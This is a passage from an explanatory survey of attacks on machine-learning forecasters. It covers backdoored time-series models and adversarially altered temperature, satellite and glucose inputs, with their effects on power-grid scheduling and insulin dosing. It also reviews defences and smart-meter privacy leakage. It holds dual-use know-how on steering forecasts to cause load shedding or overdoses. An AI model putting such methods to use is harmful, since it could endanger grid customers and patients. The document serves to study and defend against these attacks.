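The second part requires the same access to live readings as a false-input attack. BackTime's trigger appears in 30% of the series. In a network of 300 sensors, the attacker would have to change 90 of them for four consecutive readings, using offsets calculated from the latest data. Only someone with access to a central feed could realistically do this. BadTime needs less access to live readings, since its experiments used two series. Nguyen and colleagues call its assumptions unrealistic because it needs control of the training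 process and of every input series. The objection about training is fair, but the current version of BadTime does not need control of every input series.

The attack is more plausible when the same system gives an attacker access to both the training history and the live inputs. Many forecasters retrain regularly on readings that first arrived as live inputs. An attacker inside the system that collects those readings could poison the history as it accumulates and later send the trigger. An attacker inside an outside training service would still need a separate way to reach the live inputs.

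An attacker who can already change live readings may not need a backdoor, since false readings can also mislead a sound model. With a backdoor, though, a small, ordinary-looking change can produce a forecast the attacker chose in advance, which could be chosen to influence a particular decision, such as how many power stations a grid operator starts. However, a backdoor takes months to prepare, and a single retraining on clean data could undo that work.

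With the heatwave trigger described in the previous section, the attacker would not need live access. To plant it by poisoning, they could lower the demand figures only in the example utility's records for temperatures above 35 °C, which would take far fewer edits than BackTime requires. BackTime, BadTime and TDBA all rely on a trigger that the attacker writes into the data, so their results do not show how well a heatwave trigger would work.

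## False readings fed to a sound model

Even a model with sound code, weights and training data will give a wrong answer if its input is wrong. If the example utility's weather feed reports 27 °C when the true forecast is 30 °C, the formula returns 1,000 + 20 × 9 = 1,180 MW instead of 1,240 MW. That is 60 MW, or 4.8%, too low, and the control room may schedule too few power stations. The hash of the model file would still match, and a test with saved inputs would give the right outputs.

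### Choosing the change

The attacker wants a small change to the inputs that has a large effect on the forecast. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, write this as an optimisation problem. In simplified notation, with x for the inputs, δ for the changes to them and f for the model, the attacker's task is to

minimise γ × f(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

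where γ is 1 to push the forecast down and −1 to push it up. The limit ε keeps the change small enough to escape notice. Depending on the checks the attacker expects, it can cap the number of altered values, their average change or the largest single change.

With one input, the best δ is easy to find. It is −3 °C if the limit is 3 °C and the attacker wants a low forecast. The effect depends on the weather because the formula is flat below 18 °C. This change lowers the forecast by 60 MW on a 30 °C day and 40 MW on a 20 °C day, but has no effect on a 15 °C day.

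Attacks become more powerful when the model has many inputs. Suppose a model uses 24 hourly temperatures. Twelve of them raise the forecast by 5 MW per degree and the other twelve lower it by 5 MW per degree. If every reading is one degree too high, the errors cancel. If each is randomly one degree too high or too low, the forecast typically moves by about 24 MW. An attacker who picks the direction of each error to suit its weight can move the forecast by 24 × 5 = 120 MW, although no reading is wrong by more than a degree. A model can therefore tolerate ordinary sensor noise and still be vulnerable to chosen errors of the same size.

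To attack a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient of the forecast with respect to the inputs, because no single weight shows an input's full effect. They move every input a small step in the direction that shifts the forecast as intended, cut back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat.

### Attackers with and without the weights

A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient from the weights, but an attacker who can only query the model has to estimate it. For the example utility, they could submit 30.5 °C and 29.5 °C, receive forecasts of 1,250 and 1,230 MW, and estimate a slope of 20 MW per degree. This takes two queries per input, so each step of an attack on a model with 24 temperatures takes 48 queries. Chen and colleagues suggest that attackers could get query access where companies sell forecasting as a service.

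An attacker who cannot test inputs on the real model can train a substitute on similar historical data, find the changes to the readings that work best against the substitute, and use them on the real model. This works only if the two models respond similarly to the changes.

### The temperature attack of 2019

Chen and colleagues tried both methods on forecasts of Switzerland's electricity demand, which is normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. They trained three types of neural network on past demand, calendar information and temperature forecasts from an online weather service. The attacker could change each temperature by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) and knew the type of network but not its weights. The researchers simulated the attack by altering their own copy of the data, and assumed that a real attacker could gain access to the weather feed.

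*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* gives these average percentage errors (MAPE):

| Network | Clean data | Attack through a substitute model | Attack through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM (recurrent, with longer memory) | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

On the recurrent network, the query attack caused about as much error as a white-box attack. Finding the changes to the readings took less than a second on a laptop. Even with changes limited to 1 °F, the forecast moved by over 500 MW in some hours. The results for substitute models probably overstate the attacks' effect, because the researchers trained the substitutes on the same data as the target models.

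An error of 4 °F (2.2 °C) would not look strange in a weather forecast, since New England's forecast was wrong by more than 10 °F in July 2016. At 20 MW per °C, that error would put the example utility's demand forecast off by 44 MW, or 3.6%. The Swiss networks missed by 9 to 13%, so much of their error probably came from the way they combine many temperatures, not from a real link between weather and demand. False readings might affect a simpler model less.

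The altered temperatures looked similar to the originals on a graph, but the researchers did not run a detector on them. They recommended anomaly detection and robust statistics as defences but tested neither.

### Later attacks on energy forecasts

This paper started the research on attacks against grid demand forecasts, although a 2018 study had already attacked forecasts for buildings. Later researchers have tried to alter fewer readings or choose them better. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes an attack that uses the gradient to find the few most influential readings and alters only those. Its purpose is partly defensive, since an operator can use the same calculation to find which readings most need protection.

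*Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) solves its attack problem exactly, whereas step-by-step methods can stop short of the most damaging change. For networks built from straight-line pieces, like the bend in the example formula, mixed-integer linear programming can find the worst case within a given limit. An operator could use the result to learn how far a forecast could move.

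An attacker may also want to change the shape of a forecast, which matters to a factory that runs its machines when electricity is cheap. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, attacked a neural network that forecasts the next day's hourly prices in Germany. Their target turned the price curve upside down and exaggerated it:

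target price = daily mean − 3 × (forecast price − daily mean)

The attacker altered the previous day's prices and the forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power to push the price forecast towards a false target. If the daily mean is €80, an hour forecast at €100 gets a target of €20, so the factory would plan to run in an expensive hour. The researchers then removed changes that looked physically impossible, such as solar power at night. When the changes were small enough to be hard for a person to notice, factories still kept about 90% of the savings they normally made by shifting production.

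Kortmann and Cramer also review studies of renewable energy. Attackers who know the model's gradients can cause large errors in solar forecasts, and one study found wind-power models especially vulnerable when the wind is strong.

### An attack on GenCast

False readings that enter a global weather model could affect everyone who relies on its forecasts, whereas a false temperature feed affects the utilities that use it. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, a Google model that forecasts in 12-hour steps from the two latest states of the global atmosphere. GenCast starts each step with random noise and refines it 40 times. Calculating the gradient directly would therefore take too much computation, so the researchers approximated the 40 refinements with two.

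The researchers imagined an attacker who controls one polar-orbiting satellite and knows GenCast's weights, which Google has published. Satellites provide about 90% of the data that weather centres use, and a polar satellite covers the whole Earth roughly every 12 hours. About 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's system, and the researchers estimated that one satellite accounts for about 1% of the total observation error. To be cautious, they set a lower limit, allowing the attack to increase the noise in the model's inputs by at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. This is the usual gap between a short-range forecast and the final estimate of the weather.

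In the paper's experiments, the attack made tiny changes across the whole global grid of 65,160 points. The abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which makes it sound as if only a few readings were altered.

**False extremes.** The researchers chose 100 populous places at random and a date in 2022 for each, then tried to make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain there two days ahead. A forecast counted as extreme if it departed from the seasonal average by more than a threshold based on the top 1% of yearly maximum departures.

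| Target | Noise increase needed for an extreme forecast | Average change at the 0.25% limit | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | About 0.08% | +30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | +24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain | Under 0.05% | +221 mm in 12 hours | 0.20% |

A wind of 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) is about as strong as the peak winds in a weak hurricane. These figures are averages, and the paper does not report what share of attempts succeeded. Two older attacks on similar models needed more noise, and neither reached the threshold for wind or rain within the limit.

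The researchers also tried to hide three real extreme weather events by altering the inputs two and a half days before each one peaked. In the forecast for Cyclone Amphan in 2020, the heavy rain disappeared from the target region, and the storm appeared to weaken over the sea in a plausible way. Hurricane Katrina's forecast path moved away from New Orleans. The attack on the 2006 European heatwave cooled the forecast too much, producing summer temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which any meteorologist would question. These three selected cases show that hiding an event is possible, but not how often it would work.

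**Detection.** The last column of the table gives the chance that a statistical test would detect the extra noise at the level needed for an extreme forecast. The test nearly always missed the attack, even though the researchers unrealistically favored the defender by assuming that the normal amount of noise was constant and exactly known. A test for unusual patterns, such as errors that line up with the model's gradient, might do better than this one, which measured only the total amount of noise.

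### Forecasting Fails

Arif and colleagues made a similar white-box attack on FourCastNet, an older AI weather model. They tried to make its 24-hour temperature forecast resemble the forecast for four days later. With no limit on the changes to the input, the resulting forecast was closer to this target than to the real weather. It remained close to the target when they altered only one of the 20 input variables, the temperature near the ground.

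An attack restricted to South America was less successful. It changed the forecast there but did not reproduce the target, perhaps because the model mixes each region's weather with its neighbours', which dilutes a local change.

The paper stresses that its changes are smaller than random noise that FourCastNet can tolerate. The temperature-only attack was 0.565 times the total size of the noise, and the South American attack was 0.105 times. But the noise was spread over all 20 variables and the whole globe, while the attacks were concentrated in one variable. The typical change to an altered value was about 2.5 times the noise in the first attack and about twice the noise in the second, so the changes might be easier to notice than the paper suggests.

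Arif and colleagues did not test a detector. Imgrund and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they based their limit on estimates of real weather error and tested many places.

### Quality control and data assimilation

Both teams altered the model's starting state directly. A real attacker would have to alter observations, which the weather centre would process before they reached the model.

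False readings must first pass a weather centre's quality control, which checks whether each observation agrees with earlier and neighbouring ones and is reasonably close to the expected value. These checks would catch a thermometer that suddenly reads 10 degrees too low. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their attack would pass because its changes are so small, but they did not run a weather centre's actual checks.

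The second is data assimilation, which merges the observations with a recent short-range forecast. A simple version for one temperature is

estimate = forecast + K × (reading − forecast)

where K depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose the forecast is 30 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer with a typical error of 2 degrees reads 27 °C. K is then 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2, and the estimate is 29.4 °C. If the example utility used that figure, its demand forecast would be 12 MW too low instead of 60.

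Assimilation can also help a patient attacker, because each estimate feeds into the next forecast. If the true temperature stayed at 30 °C but the thermometer kept reading 27 °C and no other source contradicted it, the estimate would fall to about 28 °C after five rounds. Small errors may be hard to find in the merged state. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) notes that the uncertainty in assimilation can resemble natural measurement error.

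Nobody has yet shown in these experiments that an attacker could produce the required starting state after assimilation by altering one satellite's raw readings. Imgrund and colleagues reply that their limit was cautious, and that future AI models may read observations directly, which would let an attacker calculate the best changes to make to the readings. The attacker would also have to keep up the deception, because weather centres issue new forecasts throughout the day.

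Keeping the weights private would protect a weather model more than a demand model that accepts queries, because a weather centre runs its model on a schedule and outsiders cannot query it. An attacker who needed 1,000 trials and got one every 12 hours would need 500 days.

Attackers have interfered with weather data before, though not in this way. Arif and colleagues cite a 2014 intrusion at NOAA that affected four websites and temporarily disrupted satellite images. The intrusion interrupted data but did not secretly alter a forecast.

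### Comparing independent sources

A utility can protect itself from a single false feed by buying feeds from several vendors. If three vendors report 30, 30 and 27 °C, averaging them gives 29 °C and a forecast of 1,220 MW. The median is 30 °C, which gives the correct forecast of 1,240 MW. An attacker would have to corrupt two of the three feeds to move the median by 3 degrees. New England's staff already compare vendors, but none of the attack studies included such a comparison.

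Comparing feeds from several vendors can expose false data only if the vendors' sources are independent. If they all buy data from the same weather service, a false forecast from that service will appear in every feed, and the comparison won't reveal it.

Weather centres can compare AI forecasts with those of a physics-based model. Imgrund and colleagues considered doing this only when the AI model predicts extreme weather, which would save computing time. However, this approach would miss an attack that hides a storm, because a calm forecast would not trigger the check. Disagreement between the models also does not prove tampering, since an AI model sometimes predicts an extreme event earlier than the physics-based one. Centres could also use only trusted data sources, but leaving out the others could make forecasts less accurate.

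### Training with false inputs

Adversarial training prepares a model for false inputs by including them in its training. The developers look for the weights θ that

minimise the average of: the largest L(f(x + δ; θ), y) for any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where y is the true outcome and L is the loss. In other words, they make the model as accurate as possible under the worst change allowed. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) does this in two stages. It first trains a model on clean data, then repeatedly attacks the current version and continues training on the altered inputs with the true outcomes.

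The example shows why this can reduce accuracy. With a slope of 20, falsifying the temperature by 3 degrees changes the forecast by 60 MW. Reducing the slope to 15 would cut that change to 45 MW, but the forecast for a correct reading of 30 °C would then fall to 1,180 MW, the number the attacker wanted. A larger model can avoid some of this loss by relying more on other inputs, such as yesterday's demand. Kortmann and Cramer cite one study of solar forecasts and one of wind forecasts, and both found that adversarial training made models more robust but less accurate.

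Tang, Jiao and colleagues, in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, use a method that needs less computation for demand forecasts. Before training, they multiply some of the inputs by random factors and keep the true demand figures. A factor of 0.9, for example, turns 30 °C into 27 °C. Their test attack also multiplied inputs by a factor, so success against it would not show that the model could resist changes chosen using the model's gradient.

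Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training to take too much computation for global weather models, or to make them less accurate, and did not try it. If finding each false input took ten steps, and each step took as long as an ordinary training step, the week that ECMWF spent training its current ensemble model would become about eleven weeks.

### Repairing the inputs

An operator can also try to restore suspicious readings before they reach the model. Zhou, Canady and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Power Grid Load Predictions*, tested this on a simulated network of 109 electricity customers. Their attacker knew the forecasting model and the basic detector, and could change some meter readings by up to 20%.

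The repair uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings from all the meters together. The system repeatedly hides a random selection of readings and reconstructs them from the rest. If a meter's reported value often differs too much from its reconstruction, the system treats the meter as suspicious and replaces its reading. The adaptive version runs the repair at three levels of sensitivity. When its last forecast was poor, it gives more weight to the level that came closest to actual demand.

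The table shows mean squared error, which weights large misses more heavily, for one of the better settings. Without an attack or repair, the error was 0.126.

| Meters altered | No repair | Fixed repair | Adaptive repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.147 |
| 20% | 0.311 | 0.139 | 0.168 |
| 30% | 0.538 | 0.200 | 0.179 |
| 40% | 0.921 | 0.464 | 0.267 |
| 50% | 1.329 | 0.784 | 0.455 |

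Repair worked well when most meters were unaltered, because the autoencoder could use their readings to estimate the others. Some settings were much less effective. When the system hid 20% of the readings at a time and the attacker had altered 40% of the meters, one version of the adaptive repair raised the error from 0.921 to 0.994. An operator would need to test the settings on its own network before using them. *Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability* (Neema, Volgyesi and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator for such tests.

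Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, designed a newer system for large pretrained forecasting models, whose weights the operator cannot change. The attacker in their tests could only query the model. One of the detector's checks hides the later part of the recent readings, has the model forecast them from the earlier part, and compares the forecast with the readings received. This gives the operator evidence of tampering without waiting for future readings. If the detector rejects the input, the repair program finds a similar clean period from the same customer and uses it to decide how much of the suspicious variation to smooth away.

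The best version of the detector had an F1 score above 0.91 on every combination of dataset and attack. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Repair reduced the difference between the altered and clean inputs by up to 83%, but this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the resulting forecasts. The detector learned from labelled examples of attacks, so it may be less reliable against attacks unlike those examples.

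Repair can also fail when real demand changes suddenly. A heatwave or a factory closure can look like tampering, and a system that smooths the change away will make the forecast less accurate. Zhou and colleagues' adaptive version can correct such mistakes by comparing its forecasts with actual demand, but only if the attacker does not control the source of the demand figures. An operator that calculates demand by adding up the same customer meters would be checking false readings against themselves. A separate meter at the substation would give a better comparison.

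## From a wrong forecast to an unsafe decision

The harm from a wrong forecast depends on how people and machines act on it. A grid operator who underestimates demand by 60 MW may only have to run some expensive plants, or may have to disconnect customers, depending on how much spare capacity is running. An insulin pump has less room for error, because nobody can remove a dose once the pump has delivered it.

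### Choosing plants, setting their output and holding reserve

Grid operators use a demand forecast in two steps. The day before, they choose which power stations will run in each hour, which is called unit commitment. They have to choose early because many plants take hours to start and then have to stay on for a minimum time. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* writes the choice as an optimisation problem. In simplified form, the operator looks for the schedule that

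minimises running costs + start-up and shutdown costs

while meeting these conditions:

- Planned output equals forecast demand in every hour.
- Each running plant stays between its minimum and maximum output.
- No plant changes its output faster than its equipment allows (its ramp limit).
- Each plant stays on, or off, for its minimum time.

The second step, economic dispatch, happens on the day, when the operator sees actual demand and sets the output of each running plant to meet it as cheaply as possible. Plants that are off may take too long to start, so the operator runs more capacity than the forecast requires, and this spare capacity is called the reserve.

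Suppose the example utility keeps 50 MW of reserve. When its weather feed falsely reports 27 °C, the utility forecasts demand of 1,180 MW and schedules plants that can produce 1,230 MW. The next plant, which can produce 100 MW but needs six hours to start, stays off. Demand then reaches 1,240 MW, 60 MW more than forecast. The reserve covers 50 MW, and the utility has to buy or import the other 10 MW or cut off some customers (load shedding). With the correct forecast, it would have planned for 1,290 MW of capacity and started the extra plant in time.

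A false forecast can also shrink the reserve. If the utility set its reserve at 3% of forecast demand, it would hold 37 MW with the correct forecast but only 35 MW with the false one, and would end up 25 MW short.

### Why a low forecast costs more than a high one

If the feed reported 33 °C instead, the forecast would be 1,300 MW, which is 60 MW too high, and the utility would start a plant it did not need. Assume this costs $8,000 for the day and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs customers $10,000. If the forecast is 60 MW too low for two hours and the utility can't buy the missing power, customers go without 20 MWh, which costs them $200,000. The low forecast costs 25 times as much as the high one, although both are wrong by 60 MW. A forecast that is 40 MW too low costs little, because the reserve covers the shortfall.

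Average error does not reflect this. A forecaster that is 30 MW too low in every hour of the year has a mean absolute error of 30 MW. Another that is 20 MW too low except in the ten hours of highest demand, when it is 60 MW too low, has a mean absolute error of 20.05 MW and looks better in an accuracy report. But the first never exhausts the reserve, while the second leaves customers 10 MW short in each of those ten hours, which costs them $1 million at the assumed price.

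Errors at peak demand, such as on the hottest afternoon of the year, are also harder to correct because most plants are already running at or near full output. At night, plants that are still on because of their minimum running times often have spare capacity.

### The 2019 grid simulations

The researchers who attacked Swiss demand forecasts by altering temperatures also simulated how the wrong forecasts would affect a grid. Their first simulation treated Switzerland as a single point with seven generators, 11,900 MW of total capacity and no power lines. They scheduled the generators using the altered forecasts, then dispatched them against actual demand.

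When the attack raised the forecasts, small changes in temperature added little cost, mostly from unnecessary start-ups. Larger changes added roughly $290,000 to $360,000 on some days. This is four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000, or 17 to 21% of a normal day's costs.

When the attack lowered the forecasts, the simulated grid sometimes ran short of power. The table shows the share of days with each problem over ten weeks, with temperatures altered by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C).

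| Problem | Attack through a substitute model | Attack through queries |
|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | 27% | 31% |
| Demand changed faster than the running plants could follow | 90% | 86% |

In one example, the false forecast kept a 1,500 MW generator off, and midday demand was over 1,000 MW higher than forecast. In another, the false forecast understated how steeply demand would rise in the early morning, so the running generators could not increase their output quickly enough. The table does not include a comparison with unaltered forecasts, so it is unclear how many of the ramping problems the attack caused.

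The load-shedding figures depend heavily on the reserve, which the researchers set at 3% of forecast demand. That is about 195 to 285 MW for Switzerland's normal demand, while the attack caused errors of over 1,000 MW. Many real operators hold enough reserve to replace their largest plant if it fails. Doing so in this simulation would have required at least 1,500 MW of reserve and probably led to much less load shedding.

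Chen and colleagues' second simulation included power lines and used the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test network with 14 connection points. The attacker looks for lines and generators close to their limits, finds a nearby point where customers draw power, and tries both raising and lowering its demand forecast. The attacker keeps whichever change is more likely to alter the operator's schedule, then moves on to another point if necessary.

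An attacker who knew the network's layout and could alter temperatures by up to 5 °F (2.8 °C) caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Altering the forecast at one point was enough on more than 40 days. Unaltered forecasts led to no load shedding. The network had over 1.5 times the capacity needed for the year's highest demand, so the attack worked by leaving useful plants switched off. The researchers also tried a 118-bus network, where false forecasts at a few points led to overloaded lines and load shedding, but they describe only one day.

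Both simulations go directly from the day-ahead schedule to actual demand. The simulated operator cannot revise the forecast, start a fast plant or import power, but New England's staff can revise a forecast that turns out to be wrong. The results therefore show how often the schedule would have failed if nobody had changed it, not how often a real grid would have lost power.

### Backdoors designed around the operator's costs

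An attacker who knows how an operator uses a forecast can do more damage with the same average error. Suppose one attack makes the example utility's forecast 5 MW too low in all 24 hours, and another makes it 60 MW too low in the two peak hours and leaves the other hours unchanged. The average error is 5 MW in both cases. The reserve covers the first error, but the second leaves the utility 10 MW short in both peak hours.

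In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor called GridTroj around this idea. (The lead author is Yuxuan Chen, not the Yize Chen of the 2019 studies.) It targets distribution networks, the local grids that deliver power to homes and businesses. Network operators use forecasts of solar output and other local resources to decide, for example, when to charge batteries.

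With BackTime, the attacker picks a false pattern in advance and trains the model to reproduce it as closely as possible. With GridTroj, the attacker first works out which false forecast would cause the most trouble:

1. They scale each part of the next day's forecast up or down by as much as 30%, solve the operator's planning problem again, and choose the part where the change does the most damage.
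2. They search past data for real stretches that would be costly if the model forecast them at that time, then adjust the worst ones slightly within physical limits. Starting from real data helps avoid obvious mistakes, such as solar power at night.
3. They choose which series to alter by testing how much each one adds to the operator's costs.

A backdoored model rarely reproduces the target exactly. GridTroj therefore uses a small extra network to estimate how each deviation from the target would affect the operator. The attacker can then adjust the trigger so that the remaining errors also harm the operator.

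The researchers tested three kinds of decision on four standard networks, using simulated operations. The table shows how much worse the operator's result was than the best possible one, averaged over the networks. (The paper gives decimals, which appear here as percentages.)

| Decision | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0% | 46.2% | 59.9% | 87.3% |
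| Economic dispatch with batteries | 1.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Both, with electric-vehicle charging | 3.1% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 27.8% |

The voltage-control score combines wasted power with penalties for bad voltages, so an 87.3% increase in the score does not mean that the electricity bill nearly doubled. Economic dispatch gives a better idea of the financial damage, and there GridTroj was only moderately worse for the operator than BadTime, which ignores costs.

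When the researchers removed the step that chooses the target, GridTroj lost 85 to 95% of its lead over BackTime. On clean inputs, the backdoored model was almost as accurate as a normal one. On the 33-bus network, for instance, its mean squared error was 0.050, compared with 0.046 for the normal model.

The effect on safety was smaller than the effect on cost. Voltages left the permitted range 0.3 to 0.8% of the time on average, compared with about 0.1% with a clean model. In one example, the backdoored model forecast too much solar power, so the operator did not charge the batteries enough beforehand, had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupted vehicle charging in the evening. When the researchers assumed that the operator could not slow the charging, the planning software could not produce a workable schedule. They call this a severe security failure but did not simulate what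 would have happened next.

This attack requires more knowledge than BackTime does. Besides poisoning the training data and writing the trigger into live inputs, the attacker must observe the inputs and results of the operator's planning. An insider or a software supplier might have that access, but a compromised weather vendor probably would not.

### Blood-glucose forecasts and insulin doses

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas stops producing insulin, the hormone that lets the body absorb glucose from the blood. Many people with the condition wear a monitor that measures their glucose every few minutes. A forecaster can combine those readings with meals and past doses to predict glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and an app can use the prediction to recommend a dose. A forecast that is too high is the more urgent danger because it can lead the app to recommend too much insulin. According to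 *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), too much insulin can kill a person within hours, and too little can kill within days.

A simplified dosing rule is

dose = (forecast glucose − target) / drop per unit of insulin

Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL. A correct forecast of 100 calls for no insulin. A false forecast of 185 leads to a dose of 1.5 units, which would lower glucose from 100 to about 25 mg/dL. Anything below about 70 counts as low, and 25 is life-threatening.

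In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) tested an attack on such a forecaster. Their attacker intercepts the Bluetooth link between the monitor and the phone and changes only the glucose readings. The attacker can also read meals and doses from the phone, but does not know the forecasting model's structure or weights. The model in the commercial app that inspired the study is secret, so the researchers attacked a published neural network instead. They used eight weeks of public data from each of six patients, and no one received insulin as part of the experiment.

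The attack replaced readings with values between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or between 180 and 499 mg/dL two hours after a meal. It succeeded if the model then forecast high glucose for a patient whose glucose was normal or low. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, reports the success rates when glucose was normal. For some patients they reached 100% during fasting and 97.9% after meals, but for others they were only 67.4% and 44.2%.

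These rates are weak evidence of how often the attack would injure someone. The lower limits of 125 and 180 were also the thresholds for high glucose, so every false reading was already at or above the threshold. A model that repeated the latest reading would have failed almost every time. A forecast just above the threshold also counted the same as an extreme one. Under the simple dosing rule, a fasting forecast of 126 would lead to a dose of only 0.3 units. The researchers did not calculate the doses or simulate the patients' glucose afterwards.

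The 2024 experiment also had no safeguard between the false reading and the dose. The 2025 design adds a detector that checks each reading before the model uses it, and it requires the patient to approve each dose before the pump delivers it. The researchers tested three detectors, and one caught every false reading. They did not test whether patients would notice a bad recommendation. Neither experiment included a maximum dose, a low-glucose alarm or a finger-prick test before dosing.

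The follow-up also proposes a way to score errors by their danger instead of their size alone:

risk = S × (forecast without the attack − forecast under attack)²

The weight S is 64 when the attack makes low glucose look high, but 8 when it makes high glucose look low. An error of 120 mg/dL therefore scores eight times as much in the first case, which is more dangerous. The researchers had no medical specialists to set these weights, so the numbers are only illustrative. A grid operator could score demand forecasts similarly, giving the most weight to forecasts that are too low at peak times.

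### Limiting the dose

An attacker can cause an insulin overdose even when the software limits the size of each dose. *ReLUSyn* (2021) describes an attack on a neural network that controls an artificial pancreas, a system that measures glucose and delivers insulin automatically. The network reads the last 37 glucose and insulin values and chooses a dose every five minutes. The correct dose is usually zero, but the attacker alters the inputs so that the network repeatedly chooses a dose just under the maximum. If the maximum were 0.5 units, the patient could receive nearly 6 units in an hour.

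GlucOS, an experimental insulin-delivery system, limits how much insulin a predictive model can deliver over time. The model may be a neural network, and the designers assume it could be malicious. GlucOS runs it alongside a simple formula that uses only measured glucose and past doses. Every five minutes, the software adds up how much more insulin the model has delivered over the past three hours than the formula would have. Once the excess reaches three hours' worth of the patient's background insulin, the software restricts further doses.

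For a patient who needs one unit of background insulin an hour, a malicious model could deliver at most about three extra units. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that this could still cause low glucose, but the body keeps producing glucose, which offsets the extra insulin over the next few hours. Seven people have used GlucOS to manage their diabetes, while researchers have tested the glucose attacks only on recorded data.

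The limit would not stop the Bluetooth attack, because GlucOS treats the glucose readings as correct. False readings would skew the doses from both the simple formula and the predictive model, and the software would detect little difference between them.

According to Venugopalan and colleagues, no automated insulin-delivery system used deep neural networks as of 2024. However, Elnawawy and colleagues list an approved dosing-advice product, d-Nav, that already uses neural networks to predict insulin doses. A person who receives such advice can question it before acting on it.

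### When several safeguards fail together

A grid has several layers of protection against a bad forecast. The reserve covers small errors, and later forecasts correct many of the larger ones. Staff can start fast plants, arrange imports or ask large customers to use less. If supply still falls short, the grid's frequency drops, and protective relays (automatic switches) cut power to groups of customers to keep the whole system from collapsing. The relays respond to the frequency itself, so they work even if the forecaster is corrupted.

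Large forecast errors also happen without an attack. New England's forecast error during the cold front of July 2016 was several times the error in the Swiss simulations, but it was less harmful because it left the region with too many plants scheduled instead of too few.

Several layers of protection are much better than one only if they fail independently. Suppose the reserve, the revised forecast and the staff's review would each fail to deal with a bad forecast on one hot day in 20. If the failures are independent, all three fail on one hot day in 8,000. If the revised forecast and the review both use the same false temperature feed, they fail together, and the three layers may be little better than the reserve alone.

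Weather can also remove several layers of protection at once. During a regional heatwave, neighbouring grids may have no power to export, and most of the fast plants may already be running. An attacker can wait for such a day, whereas an ordinary forecasting error would coincide with one only by chance. The 2019 load-shedding results are more relevant on these days, because a real operator would have few of the options that the simulations left out.

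Real-time dispatch normally corrects forecast errors because it uses measurements of actual demand, but an attacker may be able to falsify those measurements too. In *Learning-Based Stealthy Load Redistribution Attacks for Market Price Manipulation in Smart Grids*, Anwar and Mahmood simulated an attacker who makes demand look higher in some places and lower in others while keeping the total the same. A line then appears overloaded when it isn't, and the operator changes the plants' output to relieve it, which raises prices in some places. The attack scored 37 on the operator's test for bad data, below the alarm threshold of 57, while random tampering scored about 520,000. The attack would not hide an overall shortage, because the total is correct and the frequency would still fall.

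Insulin dosing has fewer independent safeguards. The forecaster, the simple formula in GlucOS and a low-glucose alarm may all depend on the same sensor, so one false stream of readings could defeat all three. A finger-prick test doesn't rely on that sensor, but it helps only if the patient takes one. Patients may also feel the symptoms of low glucose, though they may not notice them in time if asleep. A grid operator usually has several hours between the day-ahead forecast and the peak to find a mistake, whereas an automated pump may act on a false reading within five minutes. The insulin can then take up to six hours to absorb fully.

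## How private data leaks from forecasting software

A glucose forecaster that predicts correctly can still harm a patient if it leaks the medical records it was trained on. This risk arises when developers train on records of individual people, such as meter readings from single homes or signals from a patient's body. Many forecasters pose little risk because they don't need such records. ECMWF trains its weather models on atmospheric data, and a grid operator can forecast a region's demand from regional totals.

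### What the records reveal

A home's electricity use rises when somebody cooks and stays low when nobody is in. According to *Communication Technologies for Smart Grid*, meter readings can show when people are away and which appliances they use, which could interest the police, tax authorities and insurers. *Data Security and Trading Framework for Smart Grids in Neighborhood Area Networks* reports that data from an ordinary smart meter can even identify the film on a television, because changes in the picture's brightness alter the set's power use. (Readings taken every 15 or 30 minutes would presumably be too coarse for that.)

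Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, trained classifiers to predict eight facts about a household from one week of electricity readings, such as whether it had a swimming pool or more than two residents. They used data from 1,208 homes in Upper Austria whose residents had described their households. They scored the predictions with a correlation coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. With 15-minute readings, the best classifier scored 0.57 for homes with more than two residents and about 0.65 for large homes, flats and homes with heat pumps. The classifier would often be wrong about a particular family, but an insurer setting premiums for thousands of customers might still find it useful.

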